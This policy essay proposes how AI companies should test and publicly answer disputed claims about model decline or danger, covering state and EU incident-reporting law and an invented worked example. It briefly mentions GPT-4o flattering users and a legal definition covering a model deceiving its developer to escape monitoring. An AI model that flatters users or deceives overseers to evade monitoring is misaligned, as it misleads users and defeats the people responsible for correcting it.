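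A second argument is that people take silence as an admission. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief who wanted earlier notice from Anthropic, told LeadDev that developers rarely interpret silence charitably. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains added that when a company changes a product without saying so, developers can't tell whether a problem is in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools.

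A company's silence about a complaint is a stronger sign that the complaint is justified if the company tests often. Suppose half of all complaints are justified, and a company tests every complaint but publishes 80% of its reassuring results and only 20% of the bad ones. Then 80% of the complaints it leaves unanswered are justified. If it tests only one complaint in ten, the figure is about 52%, because most of the unanswered complaints were never tested. Customers can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with. Announcing each test before running it removes much of the doubt, since people will notice if the result never appears.

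This argument supports quick notices more strongly than quick tests, however, since a notice like OpenAI's about Codex is enough to break the silence.

The third argument is that weak tests spread when nobody offers a better one, as BridgeMind's did in April 2026. If Anthropic had quickly re-tested the claim, it would have answered BridgeMind and given the next tester dated results to compare against. But a fast answer doesn't always end a dispute. Anthropic published a same-day comparison of Fable 5 with other models, but the order was not lifted, and the comparison left out details that outsiders needed to check it.

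### The case against

Some claims take longer to test than the dispute about them lasts. No company could have repeated the laboratory trial of 153 novices in two weeks, and a company that promises quick answers may substitute an easier question for the one people asked. Companies can save time by writing tasks, building a harness and storing old model versions before a dispute starts, since these steps take most of the time. If a company still can't test a claim in time, it should say so.

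A test that finds nothing can also reassure people too much. Suppose a complaint that a model has declined has a 50% chance of being right, and the company's test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test would detect the alleged decline 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance that the complaint is right falls to 17%. If it would detect the decline only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 46%. In both cases, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no decline. Companies should therefore publish the size of decline that the test could have missed and the setups it didn't cover. This won't fully solve the problem, because caveats tend to get lost when other people report the result, as happened with AISI's tests of Mythos Preview on undefended networks.

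Rivals and influencers could also exploit the commitment. Anyone with a large following could put a company's engineers to work by making an accusation, and a competitor could make a new one every week. Each reply would repeat the accusation to people who had missed it. To prevent such exploitation, a company can require evidence from accusers, regardless of how large their audience is. Under this rule, johnzfitch's report on the Codex settings would have qualified, but BridgeMind would first have had to say how many tasks and runs were behind its scores. The rule would disadvantage users who don't know how to collect logs, unless the product collects them when a user reports a problem, as Codex does.

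The hardest objection to answer is that the company has an interest in the result. It chooses the tasks, the settings and when to stop. If it tries five reasonable test designs, each with an independent 80% chance of detecting a real decline, there is about a two in three chance that at least one will miss it. A dishonest company could publish only a test that missed the decline, and an honest one could still bias the result by looking for errors only in tests whose results surprised it. Publishing the method first and the raw outputs afterwards limits both problems. Outside testers help too, though the company can still choose friendly ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside testing.

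These objections are good reasons to limit the commitment to claims a company can test well, and to restrict its choices once a test begins. They are weaker reasons to publish nothing, because outsiders will publish tests anyway, usually with less access. Testing also shouldn't delay an obvious fix. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, OpenAI was right to restore the old version before it could fully explain the fault.

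### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all set deadlines for reporting incidents, but none requires a company to test a capability in public because people disagree about it.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text. New York rewrote its act to match California's more closely. The governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Both states regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place additional duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's rules are in the European Commission's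 *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | A critical safety incident | The same, with the same definition | A serious incident involving its model |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe one occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
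| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Both states define a critical safety incident as stolen or altered weights that lead to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. On the published facts, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would not have qualified, since nobody has reported any such harm from it. A decline in Claude Code's quality falls far short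 of the definition.

The public wouldn't see the incident reports in any case, because California and New York both exempt them from public-records laws. The states will publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

Two other provisions matter more for disputed claims. The first forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. As worded, it covers exaggerating a danger as well as denying one, so it could apply to a company that overstates a model's hacking skill for publicity. Companies therefore have a good reason to test a claim before making it, and publishing the method would help show good faith. But the provision does not penalise silence, so cautious lawyers also have a reason to recommend saying nothing.

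The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If a company's framework promised to test credible public claims about dangerous capabilities within two weeks, New York could enforce that promise from January. But the penalty also discourages companies from making the promise, and they may remove it later if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

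Illinois's AI safety law of July 2026 is the first in the US to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the company complies with the law, and a yearly audit comes too late for most disputes about what a model can do.

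The EU code comes closest to a duty to re-test. Before a company releases a model, it gives the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, for example because new evidence suggests that its assessment was materially inaccurate, it must update the report and go through the full risk assessment again. A credible public demonstration that a model can do something its developer had ruled out could trigger this duty. But the code requires the update only within "a reasonable amount of time". The updated report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The duty covers only large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

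The code does give outsiders a better chance of running their own tests. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similar to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Such access would have let outside testers measure Fable 5 without its classifiers.

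The code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Google and OpenAI agreed to it and that Meta refused, saying the code went far beyond the Act. The state laws may not last in their present form, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets.

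*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and publish their evidence while letting government bodies verify their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Until it does, the state will often have to take a company's word on a technical dispute. (One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

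### What companies have promised

In May 2025, OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with its models' results on safety tests, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025). A site like this is useful as a dated record, but it can help check a new claim only if the company has already chosen a relevant test. It could not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, for example, because OpenAI wasn't yet measuring it.

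OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside tests of frontier models. It is about critical capabilities and safeguards, so it is more relevant to a claim that a model is dangerous than to a complaint that Codex has got worse.

Status pages can give developers the early notice they asked for, as Anthropic's did in September 2025. They work best for faults that the company has already confirmed. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic also opened an X account for developers, @ClaudeDevs, where it explains changes in more detail.

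Published system prompts let outsiders check one part of an AI product for themselves. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude chat apps in 2024, and xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to them. These records are most useful if they show the exact text in use on each date and cover coding agents as well as chat apps. Under the EU code, companies must give the system prompt to the AI Office, but they don't have to publish it.

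None of these measures commits a company to run a new test when someone disputes a claim.

### A procedure

The following steps would avoid most of the mistakes made in the disputes of 2023 to 2026.

1. **Decide by published criteria.** The claim should name a product and make a comparison that someone can measure. The person who makes it should supply either a case that others can reproduce or logs that include successes. The answer should matter to customers or officials, and the company should be able to test the claim within two weeks. It should also list the claims it turned down, with a reason for each.

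2. **State the question and method before testing.** The plan names the builds, the settings, the number of tasks and runs, the smallest difference that matters, and the results that would count for or against the claim. If the tasks must stay secret, the company can publish a hash of them, as Anthropic did for undisclosed vulnerabilities.

3. **Use the build that customers get.** This means an ordinary account with the public harness, system prompt and safeguards. Internal builds helped hide both the Codex fault and the Claude Code memory bug. If the claim is about danger, the company also needs to test a version without safeguards.

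4. **Give both sides the same tasks.** Running the two builds in random order during the same hours exposes them equally to busy servers. Graders shouldn't know which build produced an answer. Tasks from complaints are worth including, but the company must rerun them on both builds. A task that someone reported because it failed will often pass on a second try, even if nothing has changed.

5. **Add a comparison model.** For a claimed decline, this can be a deliberately weakened version, which shows whether the test can detect a decline at all. For a claim that a model is unique, it should be the best rivals, with equal budgets and suitable harnesses. For a claim of danger, it should be the best model that an attacker could already use.

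6. **Check for hazards before release.** Someone outside the test team decides what would help an attacker or expose customers' data. The company should set the rules for withholding material before it sees the scores, because otherwise it could use safety as an excuse to hide a bad result.

7. **Publish an interim report without scores.** It says what the company's records show, how far the test has got and whether engineers have found a fault. Early scores would tempt the company to stop as soon as it liked them. If engineers find a fault, they should repair it at once and keep the faulty build for the test.

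8. **Publish a final report, with raw outputs where that is safe.** If the full set is too sensitive, a random sample is better than chosen examples. The EU code requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples per evaluation. Five is very few: if a tenth of the outputs had grading errors, a sample of five would include one only 41% of the time. With 50, the figure is over 99%. If the claim turns out to be right, the report should also cover what Jethwa asks of a postmortem, namely what changed, when, who was affected and how the company will prevent a repeat.

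9. **Bring in an outside evaluator when the stakes are high.** A claim that could lead a government to restrict a model is an obvious case. The European Commission defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The evaluator also needs the right to publish an unfavourable verdict. Contracts and security checks can easily take more than two weeks, so the company should arrange them before a dispute begins.

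### An invented example

In this made-up example, a company called Halden updates its coding agent on March 1. On March 9, a customer claims that the agent has got worse at fixing bugs and posts logs from 400 sessions before and after the update, including successful ones.

- **Day 0.** Halden writes on its status page that it is investigating and has no conclusion yet. It saves both builds and asks users to send in their sessions.
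- **Day 2.** Halden publishes its question: does the March build fix fewer bugs than the February build at default settings? It will run 1,800 tasks once on each build. In 300 of them the agent has to resume after a 75-minute break, because many complaints mention resumed sessions. Halden will treat a drop of 3 points as important. If the result is unclear, it will run a second set of 1,800 tasks.
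- **Days 3 to 8.** Halden runs the tasks, along with a smaller trial in which it deliberately lowers the reasoning effort. At $2 to $3 per run, the main test costs $7,200 to $10,800.
- **Day 7.** The interim report lists the three changes in the March update and says that 80% of the runs are complete. It gives no scores.
- **Days 9 to 13.** Graders who don't know which build they are looking at check a random sample of the results. A separate team removes customers' code from the outputs.
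- **Day 14.** Halden publishes the final report.

If about 20% of the tasks have a different result on the two builds, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±2.1 points. Under its plan, Halden will consider the claim supported if the whole range is above zero, and a 3-point drop ruled out if the whole range is below 3. Otherwise the question remains open.

| Tasks that only February's build solved | Tasks that only March's build solved | Drop, with 95% range | Wording this would justify |
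|---|---|---|---|
| 221 | 140 | 4.5 points (2.4 to 6.6) | "The March build fixes fewer bugs than the February build. We have restored the February build and are looking for the cause." |
| 183 | 177 | 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.4) | "On these tasks, at default settings, we can rule out a drop of 3 points or more. There may be a smaller drop, or a fault in a setup we did not test." |
| 197 | 163 | 1.9 points (−0.2 to 4.0) | "This test can't tell us whether the agent is unchanged or 3 points worse. We are running the second set of tasks and will report by day 21." |

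The second result would not justify Halden saying "Our agent has not got worse". If Halden got the first result, it would have to undo the three changes in the update one at a time to find the cause before blaming any one of them.

If nothing has changed, this plan gives the second result about 81% of the time, the third about 16% and the first, a false alarm, about 2.5%. If the agent really is 3 points worse, the chances of the first and second results swap. The second set of tasks narrows the margin to about ±1.5 points, but looking at the data twice raises the chance of a false alarm to about 4%. Halden has to announce the extra tasks on day 2, because a company that can keep adding tasks can often get the result it wants by stopping when that result appears.

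Halden should also report results for the 300 interrupted tasks separately, because the overall average would dilute the effect of a bug that occurs only in resumed sessions. This could still miss small faults, since 300 tasks are only enough to reliably detect a drop of about 7 points or more.

If the customer had claimed instead that the agent could write working exploits for flaws in widely used software, Halden would first have had to warn the software's developers privately. An outside evaluator would then have run the agent without safeguards, alongside weaker models that anyone can use, on the same flaws and with the same budget. On day 14, Halden could have published the number of attempts, each model's success rate and the evaluator's verdict, but it would have held back the exploits at least until the developers had fixed the flaws and users had installed the fixes.
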